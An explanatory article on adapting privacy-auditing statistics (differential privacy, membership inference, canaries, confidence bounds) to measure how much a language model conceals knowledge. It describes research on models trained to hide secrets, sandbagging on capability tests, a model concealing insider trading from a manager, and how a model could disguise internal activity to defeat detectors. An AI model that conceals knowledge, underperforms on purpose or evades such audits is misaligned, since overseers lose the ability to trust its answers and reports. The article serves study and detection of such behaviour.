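# Using privacy-auditing statistics to measure how much a language model conceals

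## What privacy audits and hidden-knowledge audits each measure

A privacy audit measures how much a trained machine-learning model reveals about individual records in its training data. The auditor flips a coin for each record in a set to decide whether to include it in the training data, then uses the trained model to guess which records were included. If the guesses are right much more often than chance would explain, the model leaks information about those records. From the number of correct guesses, the auditor calculates a minimum amount of leakage at a stated confidence level.

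A hidden-knowledge audit looks for information that a language model holds and can use but does not state when a user asks. Researchers usually build a model with a known secret, try various ways to extract it, and report how often each works. These studies are newer than privacy audits, and their statistics are less settled. In principle, researchers could use the planted records and confidence bounds of privacy auditing to estimate how much a model conceals, with a stated chance that the estimate is too high. No published audit appears to have done all of this, although most of the parts exist separately.

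### Differential privacy

Leakage needs a unit. Privacy researchers take theirs from differential privacy, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as a technology for quantifying the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A randomised procedure M, such as the training of a model, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

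Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Changing one record can therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ (delta). If ε (epsilon) and δ are both zero, the output has the same distribution with and without the record, so nobody can learn from it whether the record was there. An ε of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7, and an ε of 8 allows a factor of about 3,000. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, call the worst-case meaning of such a large ε dubious.

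The blogger Ted, on the site *Ted is writing things*, explains the idea with a survey about illegal drug use. Each participant flips a coin in private. On heads, the participant answers truthfully. On tails, the participant flips again and answers Yes for heads and No for tails, regardless of the truth. A drug user therefore answers Yes with probability 3/4, and a non-user with probability 1/4. The ratio between the larger and smaller probability is 3 for both Yes and No, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. With a participant's true answer as the one record, the survey therefore has an epsilon of about 1.1 and a delta of zero. A Yes is some evidence that the participant has used drugs, but the participant can always say it came from the coin flips.

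### Upper bounds from proofs, lower bounds from audits

Anyone can calculate epsilon exactly for the survey, but this is rarely possible for the training of a large neural network, so researchers bound the true value from above and below.

A proof gives an upper bound on epsilon, based on the random noise that the training algorithm adds. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) reports such a bound for a language model with one billion parameters. The model's epsilon is at most 2.0, which allows a factor of about 7.4, with a delta of roughly one in nine billion.

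A privacy audit gives a lower bound on epsilon. If an attack succeeds often, epsilon must be at least a certain size, because a smaller epsilon would have made that much success very unlikely. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) audited an image classifier whose proved epsilon was at most 4 and obtained a lower bound of 1.8. The true value probably lies between those figures. A lower bound above the proved upper bound would probably mean a mistake in the proof or the code, and much early auditing was meant to find such mistakes.

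Modi and colleagues cite audits of DP-SGD, the standard private training algorithm, with lower bounds within about 30% of the proved upper bound. They then added a filter that removes unusual training records, which tends to catch the ones auditors plant. The proved bound stayed the same, but a broad set of existing audits now returned a lower bound near zero. The filtered training may be more private than the theory shows, or the available attacks may fail to detect some leakage. Modi and colleagues leave both explanations open, and both are possible for any low audit result.

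The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. In *VaultGemma*, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and repeated copies of a sequence count as separate records. Google's team tested about a million training samples and detected no memorised text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead tested passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. Given the first 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next 50 exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.9% for a related Google model trained without differential privacy. This is consistent with the proof, because five copies of a sequence are five records, and applying the inequality five times allows a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A small epsilon per record does not mean that a language model failed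 to learn a fact, because the facts it knows well have usually appeared in many documents.

### Membership inference and its error rates

Privacy audits usually attack a model with membership inference, which means guessing from the model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same source. The attacker may query the model and must then guess whether the record was in the training set. A simple attack uses the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a record. Training lowers the loss on training records, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss is below a chosen threshold.

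The attacker's true-positive rate is the share of members it correctly labels as members, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. Accuracy combines the two rates into one figure. Carlini and colleagues imagine one attacker who identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and flips a coin for the rest, and another who is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both are 50.05% accurate, but the first fully exposes some people while the second exposes practically nobody. The simple loss attack resembles the second attacker. On an image classifier, it was 60% accurate but found no members when the threshold was strict enough to hold the false-positive rate at 0.1%.

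The two rates lead directly to a bound on epsilon:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

In the drug survey, an attacker who believes every Yes has a true-positive rate of 3/4 and a false-positive rate of 1/4, so the formula gives the survey's epsilon of 1.1. An attack that finds only 5% of members can imply much more leakage if its false-positive rate is 0.1%, because the ratio of the two rates is then 50 and epsilon is at least 3.9.

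### Null hypotheses and confidence bounds

The formula assumes exact error rates, but an experiment can only estimate them. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes the usual steps. The auditor draws a random bit to decide whether to include the planted record, runs the procedure, and has the attacker score the output. After many repetitions, the auditor counts the right and wrong guesses, computes a confidence interval for the error rates, and converts the result into epsilon.

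Suppose an auditor flips a coin for each of 20 records, and an attacker guesses 15 of the results correctly. The null hypothesis, which the auditor tries to rule out, is that the model reveals nothing and every guess has an even chance of being correct. If that were true, the attacker would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. This is below the customary 5% threshold, so the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

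The auditor can go on to test less extreme hypotheses. If each guess had a 52% chance of being right, 15 or more would still be rarer than 5%. At about 54% the probability reaches 5%, and the auditor can reject nothing higher. That 54% is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the attacker's accuracy, and it is a good deal less than the 75% observed. Steinke and colleagues show that, with delta at zero, epsilon caps the chance of a correct guess at e^ε/(e^ε + 1). An accuracy of 75% would mean an epsilon of at least 1.1, but the 54% that the auditor can defend supports only 0.18. With 75 correct guesses out of 100 the defensible accuracy rises to about 67%, and the bound on epsilon to about 0.70. (Treating guesses as separate trials is simplest when the auditor trains a new model for each, though Steinke and colleagues proved that a similar calculation works for a single training run.)

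The bound is one-sided because the auditor wants to guard only against overstating the leak. When an audit calculates epsilon from the true-positive and false-positive rates, as in *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026), it uses a low estimate of the first and a high estimate of the second, both of which lower the reported epsilon. The 95% confidence level means that, over many repeated audits, no more than 5% would report an epsilon above the true value.

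Not all published figures follow this convention. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing tool from Meta that uses the upper end of a 95% interval as its headline epsilon. For one attack on an image classifier, at the threshold where the attack found 1% of members, the interval ran from −0.75 to 1.76. The upper end suggests considerable leakage, but because the lower end is below zero, the result is also compatible with no leakage.

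### Hidden knowledge, elicitation and sandbagging

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give advice suited to a female user on subjects, such as health, where gender affects the answer. When asked directly for the user's gender, the model replies that it has no information about it. The user's gender is hidden knowledge, which here means information a model holds and can use but does not state under ordinary questioning.

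An unhelpful answer is not enough to show that a model is concealing something. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) points out that a model that hides a fact and one that never learned it can produce the same words. Auditors therefore use elicitation, which means any prompting, training or reading of internal states meant to bring out information the model has. One method is to write the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. With this kind of prompt, auditors in the gender experiment guessed correctly more than 90% of the time.

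Dingeto's method reads a model's internal states. It adapts a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto gave eight models multiple-choice questions, told them to deliberately answer incorrectly, and used their internal activity to infer which answer they were concealing. The method identified the concealed answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Dingeto says a model trained to disguise its internal activity can defeat the method.

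Experiments like these need a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to show a behaviour so that others can test their methods against a known answer. Here, the researchers must already know what the model is hiding. *AuditBench* (2026) adds that the model must also not readily reveal this when asked directly, since a model that does is trivial to detect and a poor stand-in for real concealment.

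A model can also conceal a skill. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, such as one that measures whether a model could help with something dangerous. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied it with password-locked models, which perform badly unless a password appears in the prompt. To qualify as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, which showed that the skill was present. Taylor and colleagues separate elicitation from detection. Elicitation succeeds if it restores performance, whatever caused the underperformance. Detection has to identify sandbaggers without flagging benign models, which proved hard because the extra training that restored the sandbaggers' scores sometimes raised benign models' scores too.

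Outside such constructed cases, it is hard to establish that a model is acting deliberately. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test in which the model reads in a note that it has answered ten questions correctly and that models with more than ten correct answers will lose capabilities. A wrong answer counts as sandbagging only if a second model reads the full transcript, including the reasoning, and classifies the error as intentional.

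### The two audits side by side

| | Privacy audit | Hidden-knowledge audit |
|---|---|---|
| What is secret | Whether a given record was in the training data | A fact or skill that the model does not show under ordinary questioning |
| Who attacks | An auditor in the role of an outsider who wants the record | An auditor, human or AI, who wants to know what the model holds |
| What is random | The coin flip that puts each record in or leaves it out | Usually only the model's sampled replies; researchers choose the secret |
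| What the auditor knows to be true | The result of every coin flip | The secret trained into a model organism; for an ordinary model, often nothing |
| What number comes out | A lower bound on epsilon, with a stated confidence | A success rate, with and without elicitation |

The row on randomness matters because a coin flip guarantees that an attacker who learns nothing from the model will be right half the time. Exam questions have no guaranteed chance rate, because people chose the correct answers and wrote the wrong ones around them. On questions that the models in Dingeto's study did not know, the readout still picked the correct option 28% to 40% of the time, above the nominal 25%. Partial knowledge or clues in the wording could explain the excess.

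The two audits also differ in purpose. Privacy auditors want to know whether information can escape by any route an attacker might find, while hidden-knowledge auditors want to know how much a model withholds under ordinary questioning. Suppose one model never learned a set of planted facts, a second states them to anyone who asks, and a third denies them to ordinary users but reveals them to a skilled attacker. A good privacy audit would return a low epsilon for the first model and a high one for the other two. Only the third model is concealing anything, and to distinguish it from the second, the auditor has to measure ordinary answers as well as the attack's results.

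## Stating the claim: possession, disclosure and the gap between them

A concealment audit starts with a written claim that names the facts, the questions and the rule for marking answers, because changing any of these can change the result. Suppose an auditor draws 200 facts at random from a longer list and writes one ordinary question about each. The claim uses three quantities:

- Possession is the share of the facts that the model holds.
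- Default disclosure is the share that the model states in reply to the ordinary questions.
- Elicited disclosure is the share that the auditor obtains with a named elicitation method, such as writing the opening words of the model's reply.

The concealment gap is possession minus default disclosure. If a model holds 70% of a set of facts and states 20% of the set by default, the gap is 50 percentage points.

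How much a model appears to disclose depends on the rule for marking its replies. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese Qwen models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. A second model marked each reply as a refusal or an answer, and marked each fact on a prepared list as mentioned, not mentioned or contradicted. The "chat" score treats each reply separately. The "interrogation" score pools ten replies to the same question and counts a fact as disclosed if more of them mention it than contradict it. If two of the ten replies mention a fact and none contradicts it, a user who asks once has a 20% chance of seeing it, but the interrogation score counts it in full.

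The choice of questions also affects the scores. Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions and kept the 100 that one of the models answered least accurately. They note that choosing questions the models always refuse would have made the models look much less honest. Their default scores therefore describe a deliberately difficult set of questions and are weak evidence of how often the models are truthful about Chinese politics in general. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which examines how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is only a claim about a testing configuration; the same applies to claims about concealment.

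### Which quantities an audit can bound

Default disclosure is the easiest to measure. If the model states 40 of the 200 facts, its default disclosure is 20%, with an ordinary 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 26%. The interval applies to the longer list, because the auditor drew the 200 facts from it at random.

Once the auditor has corrected for lucky guesses, elicited disclosure gives a lower bound on possession, because nobody can extract a fact that the model does not hold. Any lower confidence limit on the corrected figure is therefore also a lower limit on possession. Without the correction, a model that holds 20% of the facts and guesses the rest would appear to disclose about 40% of them on four-option questions.

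Elicitation cannot put an upper limit on what a model possesses. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, made this point about AI capabilities in general, and Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a version of it. Mahran describes the model and its evaluator by the inputs that each can tell apart. A model that cannot distinguish two inputs has to answer them in the same way, so an evaluator who can distinguish them will notice. A model that makes every distinction the evaluator makes can hide any further ability by answering as a weaker model would, and no test of behaviour can detect an exact imitation. The proof assumes that the model can work out how the weaker model would answer, which real models may not always be able to do.

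A model can also fail to state facts it knows without strategically concealing them. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found correct answers that a model ranked first internally but never produced in 1,000 attempts. The only firm upper limit on the gap is the share of facts that the model leaves unstated. If the model discloses at least 15% of the facts by default, the gap cannot exceed 85 percentage points, which is rarely a useful limit.

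An auditor who only wants a minimum for the gap can use elicited disclosure in place of possession. Judging how good an elicitation method is requires separate evidence of possession, because otherwise the method would be measured against its own findings. Cywiński and colleagues obtained such evidence from tasks that require knowing the secret. They asked models trained on a secret word to choose any word and give hints about it, and asked models trained on the user's gender two-option questions whose correct answer depends on that gender. The original models scored at or near chance, while the trained models did about as well as an original model given the secret in its prompt.

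### Why subtracting two privacy audits fails

An auditor who plants records and runs one privacy audit on ordinary chat replies and another on elicited replies cannot bound how much the model conceals by subtracting the chat epsilon from the elicitation epsilon. Each audit produces only a lower bound, and the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the difference between the true values.

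Suppose the auditor makes 20 guesses from chat replies and gets 15 right, then makes 100 guesses from elicited replies and gets 75 right. As calculated earlier, these results support lower bounds of 0.18 and 0.70. The bounds differ by 0.52 only because the auditor made more guesses from the elicited replies. The auditor was right 75% of the time in both audits, so the two kinds of reply may leak the same amount, and the difference does not establish concealment.

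The error can also hide a real difference. If the true epsilon is 0.5 for chat and 5 for elicitation, a weak elicitation attack might produce a lower bound of 0.4. A chat audit could also produce 0.4, and the difference between the bounds would be zero. Both bounds would be correct, since 0.4 is below both true values. To subtract chat leakage safely, the auditor needs an upper bound on it, but a privacy audit provides only a lower bound.

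*Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) shows how much lower bounds can vary for a single system. Aketi and colleagues audited Private Evolution, which produces synthetic text by having users' devices vote for the candidate texts closest to their private records. A server receives the vote totals with random noise added. The proved epsilon was 1.695. They tried eight ways of detecting whether a particular user had taken part. With Yelp reviews, the lower bounds ranged from 0.27, when the server used its normal list of candidates, to 1.11, when it planted a user whose records were random strings and added matching candidates. The mechanism and its guarantee were the same throughout, so the difference reflects the strength of the attacks.

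Privacy researchers have disagreed over a similar comparison, between measured leakage and epsilon, the proved upper limit on leakage. Lu and colleagues had suggested that leakage depends on the dataset. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) argue in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that most of the variation came from attacks weaker than the definition of differential privacy allows. With a stronger attack, they measured leakage close to epsilon across a range of datasets.

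Even an exact epsilon for chat replies would not measure default disclosure, because a privacy attacker can use any trace of a record, such as a slight preference for certain words, while default disclosure counts only facts that the model states.

### A lower bound on the gap

A valid calculation works with shares of facts, and combines a low estimate of elicited disclosure with a high estimate of default disclosure:

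concealment gap ≥ lower limit on elicited disclosure − upper limit on default disclosure

For 95% confidence overall, the auditor divides the 5% chance of error between the two limits and calculates each at 97.5% confidence. The result can overstate the gap only if at least one limit is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 2.5% plus 2.5%, or 5%. This bound holds even if the auditor uses the same 200 facts for both measurements, because the two errors don't have to be independent.

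Suppose the model states 40 of the 200 facts by default and 120 under elicitation, and the questions are open-ended enough that lucky guesses are negligible. The lower limit on elicited disclosure is about 53%, and the upper limit on default disclosure is about 26%. The observed difference is 40 percentage points, but some of that could be luck in the choice of facts, so the auditor can claim a gap of at least 27 points.

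Privacy auditors already combine limits in this way when they calculate epsilon from an attack's error rates. Aketi and colleagues report the highest result from five planted users, so they divide their 5% error allowance among the five, and then among four limits for each user. Each limit has at most a 0.25% chance of being wrong. An auditor who tries several elicitation methods and reports the best one has to divide the allowance further for the same reason.

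*Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) explains why auditors cannot rely on raw counts. An attack that correctly identifies one member and wrongly labels nobody has a measured false-positive rate of zero, which would make the lower bound on epsilon infinite, but two more trials could reduce that bound to zero. A measured default disclosure of zero needs the same caution, because if a model states none of 20 facts, the upper confidence limit on its default disclosure is still about 17%.

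### What the two figures describe

Epsilon describes a training procedure across all possible datasets. An auditor can therefore plant very unusual records and, if the attack succeeds, report a lower bound that applies to the whole procedure. *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (2017) defines a narrower measure that depends on the particular dataset and record as well as the algorithm. *Probing the Transition to Dataset-Level Privacy in ML Models* (2023) argues that people who plan to use a single trained model need a measure of that model's privacy.

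A concealment gap applies even more narrowly, to one model, one set of facts and one way of asking. If the developer retrains the model, even with the same procedure, the auditor has to measure the gap again.

The gap is also an average, whereas epsilon describes the worst case. Suppose half the facts on a list are about chemistry and half are about sport, and the model holds all of them but states only the ones about sport. The gap is 50 percentage points for the whole list, 100 for chemistry and zero for sport. An auditor who chose the list after seeing the answers could report almost any gap from zero to 100 points. A complete claim might read: "On this list of facts, with these questions and one reply to each, the share the model holds exceeds the share it states by at least 27 percentage points, with 95% confidence."

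### When an unstated fact counts as concealed

A gap shows that the model holds facts it does not state, but not why it leaves them out. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* describes deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. Lying requires an insincere statement, and withholding information differs from both lying and deception. A language model's intentions are hard to establish, so researchers usually define concealment by what they can test.

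For Cywiński and colleagues, a model conceals knowledge if it applies that knowledge in other tasks but denies having it when asked. This definition does not require the model ever to have been honest. However, it works only for knowledge that affects other behaviour, and many isolated facts, such as an invented person's date of birth, would affect very little. It also leaves open whether the model could put the knowledge into words. The model trained on the user's gender never saw the gender stated in its training examples, and might have learned to give suitable advice without being able to name the gender. Prompts that start the model's answer for it do succeed, which suggests that it could name it.

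Dingeto compares two conditions. A model knows an answer if it gives that answer when it has no reason to hide it, and conceals the answer if it then chooses a wrong one in a different condition. To exclude lucky guesses, Dingeto's test treats a question as known only if the model answers correctly with the options in every rotated order. With four options, random guessing would pass about once in 256 attempts. This definition suits isolated facts better, but it requires a condition in which the model is honest. It also counts every wrong answer to a known question as concealment, even if the change of prompt merely confused the model. A confused model should still get about 25% right by chance, so an overall score well below 25% suggests that the model recognises the correct answers and avoids them.

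Other researchers label a model as concealing based on how they made it. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) used prompts or training to make models feign ignorance of a topic, such as athletes or wars, and treated the original models as honest. This lets an auditor practise on models already known to conceal. But the label applies to the whole model and does not establish which of the unstated facts the model holds.

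None of these definitions requires proof that the model intends to mislead anyone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to testing for intent. A model plays a stock trader who has used a secret tip about a merger and must later say whether it had inside information. A Gemma model's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager reading the report did not already know about it, and a Qwen model's was 13 points higher. The size of the effect depended on how the researchers framed the situation, and a follow-up experiment on the wording of the manager's beliefs was inconclusive. An auditor claiming intent needs evidence of this kind in addition to the gap.

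Forgetting is, in principle, easier to separate from concealment. The model no longer possesses a forgotten fact, so that fact does not add to the gap. An auditor who assumes that the model still possesses every fact from its training will wrongly count forgotten facts as concealed. Dingeto treats knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or other trigger can recover it without changing the model's weights, and as erased if none can. But light retraining can restore some of the knowledge developers tried to erase. Anyone stating the claim therefore has to specify whether the auditor may retrain the model, because this affects which facts count as possessed.

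Refusals add to the gap because the fact is still not stated. But a refusal at least shows the user that the model is withholding something, whereas a false answer or a denial of knowledge misleads the user. Casademunt and colleagues' marking scheme allows refusals, contradictions and omissions to be reported separately, which is more informative than a single total.

Sometimes a model does not state a fact because nobody asked for it. Casademunt and colleagues collected more than 1,500 facts for 90 questions, or over 16 per question. They had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times and kept any fact that appeared at least three times. A full and honest answer could easily leave out several of these facts. The Qwen models may also never have learned some of them, since the list came from another model. An auditor can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking about each fact separately and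 choosing facts that the model is known to have had a chance to learn.

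## Choosing and planting the test facts

The surest way to know that a model had a chance to learn a fact is to put the fact in its training data. Privacy researchers call a record planted for this purpose a canary. To measure concealment with canaries, an auditor has to choose a pool of possible facts, draw from it at random, and decide how many facts to plant and how often the model should see each one. They then have to check that the model learned the facts and teach it not to state them.

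### The pool and the random draw

*Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines a canary as a random prefix followed by a random secret. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), for example, the prefix is an email from an invented sender and the secret is a code assigned to that sender.

Auditors can sort the canaries into sets, plant one from each set at random, and have the attacker guess which one, instead of flipping a coin for each canary. *Hubble* (2025), a set of language models built for studying memorisation, includes an experiment of this kind. The researchers took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, planted one of each pair at random, and tested whether the model preferred it to the other. The sentence left out is a decoy, an alternative that the same draw could have planted. Sets suit facts better than coin flips because a question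 about a fact has one right answer and many wrong ones that can serve as decoys.

The planted facts and the decoys must come from the same pool. Panda and colleagues point out that many earlier membership attacks on language models succeeded mainly because members and non-members came from different sources. If the planted facts came from 2023 news and the decoys from 2025 news, an attacker could separate them by date without learning anything from the model.

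Invented people are a convenient source of facts, since no other document mentions them. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) uses 400, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. The professions and hobbies come from pools of more than 400 each. The training data includes the four statements about each person in all 24 orders, so that the order provides no clues. To test the model, the researchers supply three of the statements and let it complete the fourth.

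The biographies in *Hubble* are meant to be more realistic, which makes some of their facts easier to guess. Its program picks a nationality at random and then chooses a name, birthplace and university to fit, so anyone who learns the nationality can narrow down the birthplace. The dates of birth and email addresses are random and make better secrets. The surrounding text also matters, because documents made by filling in a template are more formulaic than the text models usually learn from. *FictionalQA* (2025) therefore presents invented facts in a variety of web-page styles.

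### How many facts, and how often

Facts can be planted without disturbing the rest of training. Panda and colleagues used 1,000 canaries in a dataset of 36 million tokens. Each secret was a single token, so the secrets made up about 0.003% of the data. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments at once while training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, changing 1.8% of its training data. The model scored 55.2% on benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments, compared with 55.5% for a matching model trained without them.

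Making sure that the model learns the facts is harder. In one of the ten experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk took four texts about invented subjects and had another model paraphrase each one 10,000 times. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured how likely the model was to answer questions about the texts correctly, then adjusted how many paraphrases it added to the training data to keep this probability close to a rising target. At the end of training, the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. An auditor who assumed that the model had learned everything in the texts would have counted the other 75% of the answers as concealed.

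Repeating a canary makes it easier to detect. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that planting a rare-token canary 16 times instead of once doubled its measured privacy risk. In Panda and colleagues' audits of private training, the lower bound on epsilon was zero when the model was trained on each canary about once, and 0.91 when it was trained on each about ten times. *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, was trained on book passages that its developers planted between 1 and 128 times, so an auditor can vary repetition even in a full-scale training run. However, facts repeated 100 times are a poor substitute for secrets that would have appeared in only a few documents.

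### Making canaries easy to detect

Much of the privacy research on canaries aims to make them as detectable as possible. Developers had usually planted random tokens, but Panda and colleagues tried secrets made from the rarest tokens in the dataset, pairs of tokens that never occur together, and tokens to which the model assigned low probability. They also added new tokens to the vocabulary and used them only in canaries. A model stores a row of numbers for each token and updates that row when the token appears in training, so its response to a new token depends heavily on whether the canary was in the data.

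They tested these canaries on ten models with the simple loss attack, at a threshold where it wrongly flags 1% of the canaries that were left out. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attack found 49.6% of planted new-token canaries and 4.2% of random ones. The kind of canary it found most often varied by model. On Llama-3.2-1B, it found 28% of new-token canaries, 44% of random ones, and 52% of unseen pairs. All of these models were trained to predict only the secret. When the Qwen model was trained to predict the whole text, as in pretraining, the attack found only 13% of the new-token canaries and 1% of the random ones.

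Panda and colleagues then audited GPT-2 models trained with a proved epsilon of 4. They planted half of 1,000 canaries and let the attacker make 100 guesses. Across four training set-ups, the 95% lower bound on epsilon averaged 0.97 with new tokens and 0.09 with random tokens. Most of that difference came from the choice of canary, since the guarantee was the same in every case. Bordt and Pawelczyk later repeated part of the comparison in pretraining and found the same order. Rare tokens were the most detectable, followed by tokens to which the model assigned low probability, then random ones.

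Canaries can also be designed automatically, as *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed for image classifiers. The program plants a random half of the canaries, trains a small model, and calculates how changing each pixel of a canary would have changed the trained model's loss. This is a metagradient, a gradient computed back through the whole of training. The program adjusts the pixels to lower the loss on canaries in the training data and raise it on those left out, then repeats the process with a different half. For a classifier of small photographs with a proved epsilon of 8, the optimised canaries gave an average lower bound of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for ordinary training images. For a handwritten-digit classifier first trained on public data, the figures were 1.47 and 0.32. When the proved epsilon was 1, the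 optimised canaries were not consistently better.

Canaries planted in the same training run can interfere with one another. If two canaries are similar, training on one also lowers the loss on the other, so the attacker cannot tell which one the model saw. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) look for images that strongly affect the model's loss on themselves but barely affect its loss on the other canaries. They then adjust the pixels, penalizing canaries that the model represents similarly. On the photograph classifier, the penalty cut interference by about a factor of ten. At a 5% false-positive rate, the attack found 31% of the planted canaries with the penalty and 11% without it, compared with 15% of Boglioni and colleagues' canaries. The two kinds of canary gave similar results in audits of differentially private training.

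Neither of these teams worked with language models, but facts can interfere with each other too. If two invented people work for the same invented company, a document about one may help the model answer questions about the other. To check for this before the main training run, Bordt and Pawelczyk take a partly trained model, train it briefly on the material for one experiment, and measure the effect on all the others. When they tried this with standard benchmarks, training on the answers to an easy science test raised scores on a harder one by 6.2 percentage points. They found no such effect among their own ten experiments.

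*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) aims for canaries that look more like real data. The researchers had a language model write them at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The results were unusual but mostly still readable. The researchers then fine-tuned a Google model on emails from the energy company Enron, with 3,000 canaries planted and 3,000 held back. In one test, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and asked for the next 10. They counted the planted canaries that the model completed well, then subtracted the number of held-back canaries it completed equally well, because some endings are easy to guess. The canaries that the model completed best were less random than those that were easiest to detect by membership inference. A concealment audit has to recover a fact's content,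 so canaries that work very well for membership inference may not suit it.

### Why unusual canaries overstate recall

Because epsilon describes the worst case, a privacy auditor may plant the strangest records available. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that new tokens carry little meaning, but the audit remains valid because the guarantee holds for any initial state of the model, including one with extra tokens. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) take the same approach to private data that a developer puts in a prompt. They planted random strings of digits and letters, rare tokens, and false statements such as "The sun rises from the west", and they recommend the random strings as the default. They argue that testing only natural examples can miss the risk to unusual records.

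Very detectable canaries bring a privacy auditor's lower bound closer to the truth, but they can make a concealment auditor too confident in a search that finds nothing. The concealment auditor uses a method's recall on canaries, the share of them it recovers, to estimate its recall on secrets that nobody planted. Suppose a method recovers 90% of rare-token canaries but only 30% of ordinary facts, and a model is hiding three ordinary facts. If the method finds or misses each fact independently, the chance of missing all three is about 34%, but an auditor who relied on the 90% figure would put it at 0.1%.

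Planted secrets can be easy to find even when their wording is ordinary, because the training that plants them leaves traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 model organisms, including six that keep a secret word. The researchers ran random web text through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens. This difference indicated the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. When the researchers added the difference to a model's activity as it wrote, the model produced text similar to its fine-tuning data. An AI agent with this information was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the fine-tuning than agents that could only chat with the models.

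Training a model to keep a secret can itself leave a trace. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes differences in a model's activations in words. On two large base models, the descriptions of every model trained to keep a word secret contained terms such as "secret word", "guessing game" or "conceal". *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning. Training had suppressed the secret word "smile", but related words such as "selfies" and "photographs" stood out. An auditor could use either kind of trace to discover that a model is hiding something, but a secret that the model picked up in ordinary training might not leave one.

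*Narrow Finetuning* reports that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removes most of the effect, but sometimes stops the model from fully learning what the researchers wanted to teach it. They also say other artefacts may remain.

### The secret-elicitation study

Cywiński and colleagues met this problem themselves. In an early draft of their study, they had not mixed unrelated conversations into the training of two of their three kinds of secret-keeping model, and methods that read internal states worked unrealistically well on one of them. They retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material. The three kinds are:

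- Word-keeping models, which play a guessing game about the word "gold", "moon" or "flag". They give hints but never say the word, and the word appears nowhere in their training data.
- An instruction-keeping model, which receives a second instruction alongside the user's question, encoded as a string of letters and digits in a format called Base64. It follows both, for instance by answering in the style of a telegram, without revealing the hidden instruction.
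- Gender models, one for male and one for female users, which give suitable advice but deny knowing the user's gender.

Each kind of model also trained on examples of refusing to reveal its secret. The word-keeping models had 300 conversations that taught the word and 150 that taught them to hide it. In one of those 150, a user demands the forbidden word and the model offers a hint instead. The instruction-keeping model had about 43,000 examples of following hidden instructions and 5,000 of concealing them. The gender models had 500 examples that taught the secret and 225 that taught them to hide it. The 225 included 75 to correct a side effect, since the models had begun to confuse the user's gender with their own.

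To check whether the models knew their secrets, the researchers had GPT-4 rate 1,000 of the word-keeping models' hints from 0 to 100 for how clearly they pointed to the secret word. The instruction-keeping model had to follow 20 new encoded instructions. The gender models answered 400 two-option questions, such as how much iron the user should consume. All three kinds did about as well as original models given the secret in the prompt. The evidence is weakest for the instruction-keeping model, because the original model could already decode some Base64.

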